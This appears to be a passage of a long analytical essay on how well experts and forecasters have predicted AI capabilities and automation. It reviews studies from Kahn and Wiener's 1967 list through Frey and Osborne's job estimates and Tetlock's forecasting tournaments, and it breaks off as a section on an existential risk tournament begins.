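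The laboratory trial doesn't rule out that AI helps, because so few people finished that only a very large effect would have been visible. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and usually got further through the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62. The models it used are also more than a year old, and the trial tested beginners, whereas the danger may come from people who already have some training.

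Together, the studies suggest that two errors may have partly cancelled out. The experts expected AI to pass the test later than it did, and they may have overestimated how much passing it would raise the risk. If so, the 0.3% estimate may have been better than one that corrected only the date. This is speculative, because nobody will be able to check the risk estimates for a long time. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would do little to show which estimate is right.

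### Why people inside a field may expect too little

People who know a field tend to judge AI by the last system they tried. Litt thinks the claims people made about AI in early 2025 were "dramatically overhyped at the time", and that many have since come true. The LEAP panellist who said that AI couldn't do creative mathematics was writing about "the current generation" of systems. Both may have been right about the AI available then. Experts can find the flaws in an AI's work faster than other people, and they can easily treat those flaws as permanent.

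Hong and colleagues' trial shows how using AI can change people's opinions of it. Between the second week and the eighth, the people with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used the models of summer 2025 were probably better judges of them, but not necessarily better at predicting the next ones, since someone who spends a day correcting an AI's mistakes learns little about how quickly its makers will fix them.

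Field experts also know the hard cases, and how people become able to solve them. Litt noticed in 2025 that the models "knew everything", and reasoned that a human with so much knowledge would certainly be doing very good mathematics. The models weren't, so he concluded that they were missing something important. He was right, but some of the missing abilities were easier to add than he expected, and the models could make up for others with what they already did better than people. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, such an AI could do a "fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do, and do it extremely well.

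Litt saw that AI couldn't do the whole job and assumed that the hardest task was safe. This is close to the opposite of Hinton's mistake, which was to assume that AI could do the job because it could do one task. Mayland guarded against Litt's mistake by reminding himself of Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks hard for people may be easy for machines, and vice versa. This is probably one reason his forecast for 2030 was twice the median.

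The remaining explanation, that people have a stake in believing their own work is hard to automate, is plausible but has little support in these cases. Litt had a reason to be careful, since he would lose $750 if he was wrong, and he says it was probably better scientifically that he lost. The LEAP panel's economists and think-tank researchers had no careers in mathematics to protect, but gave about the same forecasts as everyone else. Biosecurity experts, if anything, have an interest in AI looking dangerous, because that makes their work more important, yet most of them expected the virology result years later than it came.

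A simpler possibility is that almost everyone underestimated AI in these years, whether or not they worked in the field. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, field experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

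## How past technology and automation forecasts turned out

People remember Hinton's forecast because it failed so clearly, and a collection of famous forecasts will contain too many failures like it. Some researchers have avoided this problem by checking every item on long lists of old forecasts. Most of the lists cover technology in general, but the results show how often forecasters were right, and a few give hints about whether knowing the field helped.

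### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 "technical innovations very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". After the century ended, Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with scientific backgrounds grade each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, meaning the judges thought it a good prediction of something that had happened.

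*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many applications of lasers. Two of the four worst forecasts were about human hibernation, and the other two were about cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and generating power.

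Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were accurate, compared with no more than half in the other eight fields (infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle).

The same two men forecast all nine fields, so the gap doesn't come from some forecasters being better than others. Kahn's career doesn't fit the explanation that they knew more about computers than about anything else. He made his name as a nuclear strategist, yet at least half of the defence forecasts failed, and two of the four worst items on the whole list involved missiles or nuclear explosives. Kahn may not have thought of those two himself, because the book drew on five years of work by the institute, but he put his name to them.

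Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting cheaper and more capable every year in 1967, so a forecaster only had to assume that this would continue. Missile defence had no such trend. The computing forecasts may also have been easier to satisfy, since "pervasive business use of computers" leaves open how pervasive the use would be and how it would affect jobs. A forecast that AI will be in wide use by 2040 would be about as easy to satisfy.

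Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered whether they meant something weaker. But they would also accept even bets, give or take a factor of five, on a separate list of "less likely" innovations. That means a probability of up to 83% for those, so they must have put the main list above 83%. Fewer than half of the innovations on the main list came true. Their overconfidence appears across fields and has nothing to do with AI, so it is good evidence for one of the rival explanations, that forecasters are overconfident about everything.

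The 45% figure doesn't depend much on who grades the forecasts. The futurist Andy Hines graded the same list and judged that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close. However, Albright's eight judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, and they disagreed most about the vaguest ones.

### Whether something will happen and when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, examined whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy, using about 300 technology forecasts. Under their stricter test, a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within a margin of the predicted date equal to 30% of the time between making the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

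Of the nine forecast attributes, only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked mattered. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Quantitative methods, such as extending a series of data, were the most accurate about dates. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, because expert forecasts had the largest number of events that eventually happened.

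Hinton has defended his forecast by saying he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This kind of error is common, and it is serious for a medical student, who needs to know whether the change will come in five years or in forty.

Forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. If they mainly wanted attention or investment, we would expect them to promise things too soon. This is only weak evidence against the idea that incentives explain most errors, because Fye and colleagues could measure timing errors only for events that had happened, and the most exaggerated forecasts are about things that never happen. Also, many of their sources were reports for governments and industry, where a bold claim is rewarded less than in a newspaper.

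Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, then carried out a follow-up on longer-term forecasts, funded by Muehlhauser's employer. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. She could establish the outcomes of only 435 and used 423 in the statistics. The table leaves out two forecasting methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

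| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in data | 78 | 49% |
| Judging a trend without data | 36 | 42% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% |
| Random guess | | 21% |

The result for experts looks terrible, but almost all of their forecasts come from one report, which the research organisation RAND published in 1964. Some of its items were strange, such as the prediction that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Only 19 of the 58 events had happened, on average about six years earlier than the experts had predicted. The experts were too optimistic about most events and too pessimistic about the rest, so shifting all the dates would not correct their forecasts.

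Mullins concludes that every method did better than a guess. Her test doesn't support this, because it checked only whether a method was significantly worse than guessing. The experts did slightly worse than guessing, but the margin could easily be chance, so the fairest reading is that nobody has shown them to be better or worse.

Success also varied by subject. Forecasts about population came true 41% of the time and forecasts about technology 37%, but only 19% of economic forecasts did (17 of 91). The difference between economic forecasts and all others was statistically significant. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of AI's effect on jobs or output, though more than half of the economic forecasts used games and scenarios, which are weak methods for any subject.

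### Military technology in 2020

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found much higher accuracy. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, mostly published in the 1990s. The sources included a novel by an army intelligence officer, a magazine article, a think-tank report and the findings of a group of officers. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each judging only subjects they knew. The average score was 0.76.

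Most of the difference between Kott and Perconti's 76% and the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts probably comes from how they defined success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as arrived if, by 2020, a working system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use. If a 1996 forecast said a drone would be able to carry a laser designator in 2020, and drones could do this by 2008, they would count the forecast as entirely true. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because it was off by twelve years and they allowed an error of only 30% of the forecast's length, which here is about seven years.

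They chose that definition because, they argue, whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and war, and forecasters should predict this separately from the state of the technology. In the formula for human hours, they measured c, what a system can do, and left out a, how many people use it. Their result therefore shows that people who follow a technology closely can often say what will be possible in 20 years, but it is not evidence that forecasters can predict impact.

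As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. Forecasts about sensors averaged 0.95 and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, while those about weapons fired at visible targets averaged 0.50. Across all categories, forecasts about information averaged 0.87 and those about physical effects 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why from their data. Three studies with different forecasters, judges and rules have now found this pattern, so it is probably real.

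This suggests that forecasters should do better at predicting what AI will be able to do than how hospitals or courts will respond. That fits radiology and law reasonably well but fits mathematics badly, because almost everyone was wrong about what AI could do there. Albright's explanation may account for this. A falling price is easy to extrapolate, but in 2025 no one had a curve showing how close AI was to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

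Everyone who ran or graded the study worked for the Army, which pays for long-range research, so a finding that long-range forecasts are useful suits them. More importantly, they counted only technologies that someone had forecast, and not those that appeared without warning. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation. Remus and Levy's main mistake about lawyers was failing to foresee software that could write legal arguments, and a study that checks lists of predictions would never have counted that mistake.

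Kott and Perconti also cite a check on forecasts about a single field, mental health care. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios and forecast that half would happen within 30 years and half would not. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in 20, so the forecasters probably knew something, but the sample is too small to say how much.

### The optimism of people who know a technology best

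Governments often base technology forecasts on Delphi surveys, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's answers between rounds. The experts usually rate their own knowledge of each topic. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) used these ratings to analyse a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. The more people said they knew, the more optimistic they were. Those working in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government.

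Tichy attributes the experts' optimism to their involvement in the technology and to their underestimating how hard it would be to put into practice and spread. They were most optimistic about organisational innovations (new ways of arranging work) and the least pioneering innovations. These presumably posed the fewest technical difficulties, so most of the remaining difficulty lay in getting people to change what they do.

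This seems to support the idea that people who know a technology overlook the field that will use it, but most of these forecasts had not come due by 2002. Tichy was therefore largely comparing the top experts with less knowledgeable respondents rather than with actual outcomes, and the top experts could have been right. Some of them were also field experts, since a surgeon answering a question about surgical robots would give a high rating on both counts. Tichy recommends panels that mix experts of different grades and backgrounds, which is sensible whether or not the top experts were right.

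Doos, Packer and colleagues (2016), in *Past speculations of the future*, reviewed 15 exercises in forecasting health technologies, 13 of which had consulted experts. They found almost no research on whether such forecasts come true. One exception tested how well oncologists could pick out the new cancer drugs that would matter within five years. The oncologists were good at recognising drugs that wouldn't matter, but missed 37% of those for which doctors turned out to need guidance.

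The other exception was a review of 20 predictions about four technologies, including robot-assisted surgery and a new kind of breast scan. Five were wrong. The reviewers blamed a lack of information about when the technology would be available, unusual licensing and payment decisions, and the difficulty of predicting how much insurers would pay. These are mostly facts about the field, and they resemble the reasons that AI hasn't replaced radiologists. But these forecasters worked in health care and still got them wrong, since someone can know that insurers matter without knowing what they will decide.

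The programmer Dan Luu graded the old predictions of the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He put the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% accuracy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%. The better forecasters he found, such as Bill Gates and his colleagues at the old Microsoft, had deep knowledge of what they were predicting. The bad ones applied one or two big ideas to every subject, with what he calls a "cocktail party idea level of understanding" of each.

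Kurzweil's case fits the hypothesis best of these, since he works on AI and made predictions about many other fields. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy each year, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a year. Luu notes that the actual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries reducing early deaths, which can't continue indefinitely. A demographer would have known both facts. But Luu says Kurzweil also misread the trend in computer chips, which was much closer to his own subject, so a habit of overstating trends explains his record at least as well as ignorance of other fields.

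Luu admits his comparison is lopsided. He took forecasters from an independent list, and when none of them had a good record, he chose good ones from memory. Someone who looks for successful forecasters will mostly find people who worked in industries that succeeded.

### What survives Muehlhauser's objections

In a 2019 post for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser reviewed this research, including the studies by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti, as well as the follow-up he had commissioned. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from it.

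Many forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that could only pass IQ tests. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody kept the right records. Most forecasters also don't say how confident they are, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

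He also objects that forecasters are usually not compared with a baseline, meaning a simple method or an ordinary group of people answering the same questions. Without one, a high score may only mean that the forecaster chose easy questions. For example, the economist Bryan Caplan, who is on Luu's list, scored 100% mostly by betting against other people's wild predictions. Finally, hardly any of these exercises gave forecasters a reason to be accurate, and almost none could show why some forecasts did better than others.

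These objections rule out any general statement about how accurate technology forecasts are. The long-range success rates above run from 14% to 76%, mostly because of differences in how the forecasts were graded, so any single figure used to show that experts can or can't see 20 years ahead depends on the choice of grading rules.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the same judges applied the same rules throughout. The best example is that forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other subjects. The lack of a baseline still matters, since the computing forecasts may have been easier, but part of the finding is that computing is easier to forecast. The finding that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident also holds, because they said roughly how sure they were.

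These studies can't show whether field knowledge helps or hurts forecasts, because nobody in them gave the same questions to people inside and outside a field and then checked the answers. Experts may have scored badly in Mullins's data because of a bad report in 1964. Army scientists and officers seem to do well, but there is no record of what a well-read outsider would have said. Muehlhauser thought that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments came closest to avoiding these problems.

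### Frey and Osborne's 47%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the most famous forecast about automation and jobs, estimated that about 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine learning researcher, wrote it at Oxford.

They first met with other machine learning researchers and labelled the 70 occupations they felt sure about according to whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of the tasks, given enough data. They then described every occupation with nine ratings from O*NET, the US government's database of what jobs involve. The ratings, which included originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, measured three things they thought computers would struggle with: handling objects in awkward spaces, being creative, and dealing with people.

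Next they gave the labels and ratings to a statistical classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. For each unlabelled occupation, the classifier calculated a probability based on how similar the occupation's ratings were to those of the labelled ones. They extended the labels in this way to 702 occupations. An occupation was at high risk if its probability was above 70%, and the people working in those occupations made up the 47%.

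To check the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. According to Osborne's slides, they repeated this over 100 random splits. Given one occupation that the researchers had labelled automatable and one that they hadn't, the classifier ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. But the test compared its predictions with the researchers' opinions, not with what had happened to any job. A probability of 90% meant that an occupation looked very much like those the researchers considered automatable, but it is easy to misread as a 90% chance that the occupation would disappear.

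The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, criticizes the labels in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*. It says the researchers labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94% chance of automation. It also rejects the argument that choosing only occupations everyone felt confident about makes the labels less subjective, since labellers who share a mistaken belief will all be confident and wrong.

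The labellers were AI experts judging dozens of occupations they had never worked in. The forecast's only information about these fields came from O*NET ratings, which describe how much persuasion an occupation needs but not who is legally allowed to do the job or whether customers want a person doing it.

But the largest visible mistakes were about AI. The method gave lawyers a 3.5% probability of automation, writers 3.8% and mathematicians 4.7%, because these jobs need creativity or social skill. Language models can now do a lot of the writing and proving in all three. The method gave physicians less than 1%, three years before Hinton told people to stop training radiologists. Machine learning researchers therefore disagreed sharply about medicine, and no change in medicine explains the disagreement.

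### Rating the tasks within a job

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) started from Frey and Osborne's own ratings and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation. They objected that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but in a large international survey, only about a quarter of such clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

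Arntz and colleagues matched the occupational ratings to individual workers in that survey. They estimated how the ratings varied with the tasks workers reported and with characteristics such as education and pay, then used this relationship to give each worker an individual rating. Only 9% of American workers had ratings above 70%. Arntz and colleagues accepted everything Frey and Osborne had assumed about computers and corrected only their assumptions about what people do at work. In that sense, the fall from 47% to 9% is a very large correction to assumptions about the field.

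The drop in the number of high-risk workers is partly a result of the 70% cut-off. Suppose an occupation is rated 75%, so all of its workers count as high-risk. If a closer look shows that half of them should be at 85% and half at 65%, the average risk is unchanged, but the number of high-risk workers halves. Ratings for individuals also tend to bunch in the middle, which leaves few workers above 70%.

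A later study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, shows how much the choice of cut-off matters. It put 14% of jobs at high risk of automation (above 70%) and another 32% at between 50% and 70%, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work*, which reprints Frey and Osborne's 2018 reply to the lower estimates. A 50% cut-off would have made the OECD's figure 46%. Frey and Osborne's would have risen too, so the studies still disagree, but by less than the headlines suggest.

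Frey has defended the original number. He told the New Statesman that the OECD had used the Oxford labels and then attributed the difference to variation within occupations, without publishing a plot to show that the variation was large enough. It is reasonable to ask for that evidence. Using a worker's education or pay to rate how easily a job can be automated is also a problem, because if two people do the same work and one has a degree, the degree doesn't make the work harder for a machine.

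### What Frey and Osborne predicted

Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" (2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. It said these occupations could be automated over an unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two. The paper stated that its estimate covered what technology could do, not how many jobs would be lost, since that would depend on wages, regulation and the pace of invention.

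People who repeated it rarely mentioned this, but the misreading wasn't entirely their fault. The abstract describes the paper as examining the "expected impacts of future computerisation" on the labour market. Frey also forecast impacts himself, writing in a report for the bank Citi that retail work was likely to vanish in the coming decades, according to Axios' *Expert doubles down*. Osborne helped produce a 2017 forecast that included trends besides technology and put only about a fifth of American workers in occupations likely to shrink by 2030.

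Thirteen of the twenty years have passed, and the 47% is badly wrong so far as a forecast of jobs lost. To score it as a claim about capability, we would have to ask new experts which of the 702 jobs a machine can now do, and they would disagree as well.

### Checking the ratings against employment

Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD (2021) used the OECD's task-based ratings of automation risk to study employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew in all 21 countries. It grew by 6% in jobs at high risk of automation and by 18% in jobs at low risk. Countries with a higher average risk in 2012 had, if anything, faster employment growth, perhaps because many of them were poorer and growing quickly anyway.

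The ratings therefore helped predict which jobs would do worse than others, but not whether jobs would disappear. We would expect this from the formula for human hours, because the ratings leave out adoption and demand. Demand grew enough to raise employment even in the occupations with the highest ratings, and some employers never bought the machines.

Even the success in ranking jobs may have had little to do with the ratings. Routine factory and office work had been growing more slowly than other work for decades. Someone in 2012 who extended those trends would probably have ranked the jobs in much the same order, which is the baseline Muehlhauser would ask for.

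Michael Handel (2022), at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, took occupations that people had often named as threatened by AI and robots, and compared their recent employment with earlier trends and with the Bureau's projections for the 2020s. He found little sign that job losses were speeding up, or that the trends had changed when the new technology arrived. The occupations included radiologists, whose numbers have kept rising. Handel's data end before language models became widely available, so they can't show whether those models have changed the trends.

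### Exposure to language models

In March 2023 Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, with the economist Daniel Rock, published *GPTs are GPTs*. They wanted to rate jobs by what language models could do, and avoided the all-or-nothing labels of 2013 by rating tasks. A task counted as exposed if a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, with no loss of quality. Raters put each task in one of three groups:

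- not exposed;
- exposed to a language model alone, as with a chatbot;
- exposed only with extra software built around the model, such as a tool that searches a company's records.

An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed. There are three versions of the score because nobody knew how soon the extra software would arrive. Suppose a job has 20 tasks, and a chatbot alone would speed up four of them and other software another six. The narrow score counts only the four and is 20%. The broad score counts all ten and is 50%. The middle score gives the six half weight and is 35%. Much of the later research uses the middle score.

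"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to large language models, and about 19% had at least half exposed. A worker in the second group wouldn't necessarily lose half of their hours. If the exposed tasks took up half of the week and AI halved the time they took, the worker would save a quarter of the week.

The human raters had experience judging language models' output, and GPT-4 also rated the tasks as a check. Eloundou and colleagues admit that their human raters came from few occupations and might have misjudged how reliable a model would be at work they didn't know. So this method, like the 2013 one, drew on plenty of knowledge about AI but little about the fields.

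The 2023 ranking was very different. By its broad score, human raters judged all the tasks of mathematicians and writers to be exposed, although Frey and Osborne had put both jobs among the safest. The jobs had changed little in ten years, but progress in AI had reversed the order. A student who used the 2013 list to choose a career would have gone towards the work ranked most exposed in 2023.

### Exposure ratings against use and jobs in 2025 and 2026

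The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues do predict what people use AI for. A 2026 comparison by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found that people use AI for only a small part of the work rated as exposed, but that almost all recorded use of Anthropic's model Claude was for tasks with that rating. The raters made few mistakes in which they judged a task to be beyond AI but people found AI useful for it.

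The gap between ratings and use is wide even in computer and mathematical occupations. Raters judged 94% of tasks there to be within reach of a language model, but actual use covered 33%. Part of the gap exists because Massenkoff and McCrory could see use of only their own company's model, and many people use others. The rest could come from slow adoption, legal limits, or raters who overestimated how reliable a model is at a task.

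The evidence on employment is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used the payroll records of millions of American workers and found that, among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to learn or check their work, a pattern that is hard to explain without AI.

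Other studies have found little or no effect on workers. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs was not changing unusually fast, and that exposure scores had no clear relation to employment or unemployment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found that using chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. In 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

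These findings may be compatible. An average over all workers can hide a fall among the youngest, who are a small part of the workforce, and a firm that stops hiring juniors doesn't change the pay or hours of the people it already employs. The fall may also have a cause other than AI. Software is among the occupations most exposed to AI, but technology firms had also hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the fall after leaving out technology firms and comparing workers within the same company, so interest rates are a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

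## Are specialists better forecasters than generalists?

To test whether knowing a field makes someone better at forecasting it, researchers have to ask people inside and outside the field the same questions, then score their answers once the outcomes are known. Hardly anyone did this with the old technology forecasts. Psychologists have done it for politics since the 1980s, and others have since done it for disease, climate technology and AI. A specialist here means an expert answering questions about their own field.

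### Scoring a forecast

Most forecasting researchers measure accuracy with the Brier score, used above for the Millennium Prize forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 90% forecast therefore scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

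Exaggeration makes a forecaster's expected score worse. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. So people in a scored tournament have a reason to say what they believe that pundits often lack.

A good forecasting score takes both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who answers every question with the historical average may be well calibrated but has no discrimination.

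Forecasters also score well when the questions are easy. If only 5 of 42 questions turn out to be yes, a person who says 0% to every question scores 0.12. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with simple rules, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue".

### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, he had 82,361 forecasts from 284 people, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Jason Collins writes in his blog review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that most had doctorates and that they averaged 12 years' experience. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, staying where it was or gaining at the next election, and the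 experts divided ten points among the three. They answered questions both inside and outside their specialties.

The experts Tetlock studied barely beat a method that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. Specialists were more confident than other experts about their own field, but their forecasts were no better. A rule that predicted the recent past would continue beat them all, and statistical models beat them by much more. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that "we reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly." Tetlock saw no reason to think that distinguished political scientists were better at reading a new situation than journalists or attentive newspaper readers.

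The experts' style of thinking did affect how well they forecast. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds easily. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Similarly, the worst performers among the futurists Luu graded applied one or two ideas to every subject.

Tetlock also found that many experts later remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. This is a reason to be careful with radiologists who say they always knew Hinton was wrong, unless they wrote that down at the time.

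### What the 2005 result does not cover

The outsiders in Tetlock's comparison were experts in other areas. A scholar of the Middle East who forecasts a Latin American election still knows a lot about how governments fall. Berkeley undergraduates, the least informed group, did far worse than the experts. This suggests that becoming well informed improves forecasts a lot, but specializing further adds little. In forecasts about AI and radiology, an economist who has studied what radiologists do may be like Tetlock's outsiders, while an AI researcher who knows little about their work may be closer to the undergraduates.

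The economist Bryan Caplan raised another problem at Econlib (2005). Tetlock left out questions that experts would find dumb, which in practice excluded questions on which the field already agreed. Caplan argued that Tetlock had therefore shown experts to be overconfident about controversial questions, not about the core of what they know. This matters for forecasts of AI's effects because some of the worst errors were about settled facts that Tetlock would have left out, such as whether radiologists do anything besides read scans.

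Tetlock's experts also had nothing at stake in the survey, and probably answered many of the questions without much thought. Reviewers overstated how badly they did. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the experts were no more accurate than dart-throwing monkeys, but Tetlock has since denied that his book showed this.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock also asked some people in 1988 and 1997 to forecast up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score their answers. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists beat the other forecasters on which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). On which national borders would change, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that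 could easily be due to chance.

They had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers that make their own work important. But while everyone overestimated the risk from nuclear weapons, the specialists did so less than the others. This is some evidence against the idea that a stake in a subject distorts experts' forecasts of it, at least when they answer anonymously, as these people did.

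The study is small. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and 9 of the 34 as border specialists. Most spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, and 65% of all answers were zero because the scale had no option between 0% and 10%. The result also depends on luck. The specialists' lead grew when Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers as if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and vanished when they scored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

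Still, the difference between the two subjects makes sense. A nuclear weapons programme takes years, needs reactors or enrichment plants that outsiders can sometimes see, and is something few countries can manage. A border can move because one government collapses or one leader decides to invade. If the same holds for AI's effects, field experts should do well at forecasting things that change slowly and leave records, such as how workers spend their hours. They may do no better than anyone else at forecasting what a court or an insurer will decide.

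### Superforecasters against experts

Tetlock's book came out before anyone had identified superforecasters, so it can't show how they compare with specialists. Many people think the question is settled because a newspaper reported that the best amateurs in a US government tournament beat intelligence analysts by 30%.

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed every study they could find. They were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they were less sure that they beat experts and found surprisingly few studies comparing the two. They traced the amateurs' 30% advantage to a paper in which the amateurs' forecasts were pooled with a much better method than the analysts'. The amateurs' method gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast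 towards 0% or 100%, while the analysts traded on an internal prediction market. The plain average of the amateurs' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. In a later article for IFP, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin put the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

Readers then noticed that the amateurs' pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters, so the paper had never compared superforecasters with analysts. Leech and Yagudin corrected their review, and Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, later confirmed the point. Another reader pointed out that the analysts had picked their own questions, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the rouble.

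A search for studies comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts found only one. It covered 217 questions about infectious disease, and the experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts. People who were both did best. However, the experts had volunteered to make forecasts and may have been better at it than their colleagues, so the gap between forecasters and typical experts could be wider.

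Either group can do better in an individual case. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths. But they didn't think Russia was more likely than not to invade Ukraine until the middle of February 2022, while US intelligence had been warning of a "notable" risk since early December 2021.

Yagudin helps run a forecasting group, so he and Leech had some stake in forecasters winning, which makes their doubts more credible. They also suspected, with 40% confidence, that knowledge matters more in complicated subjects such as machine learning. They wrote that an outsider may not even understand the questions in research mathematics. Mayland's forecast for the Millennium problems suggests a way around this, because he judged the person making the claim instead of the mathematics, but nobody can score that forecast yet.

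### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to predict threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute published the scores that September.

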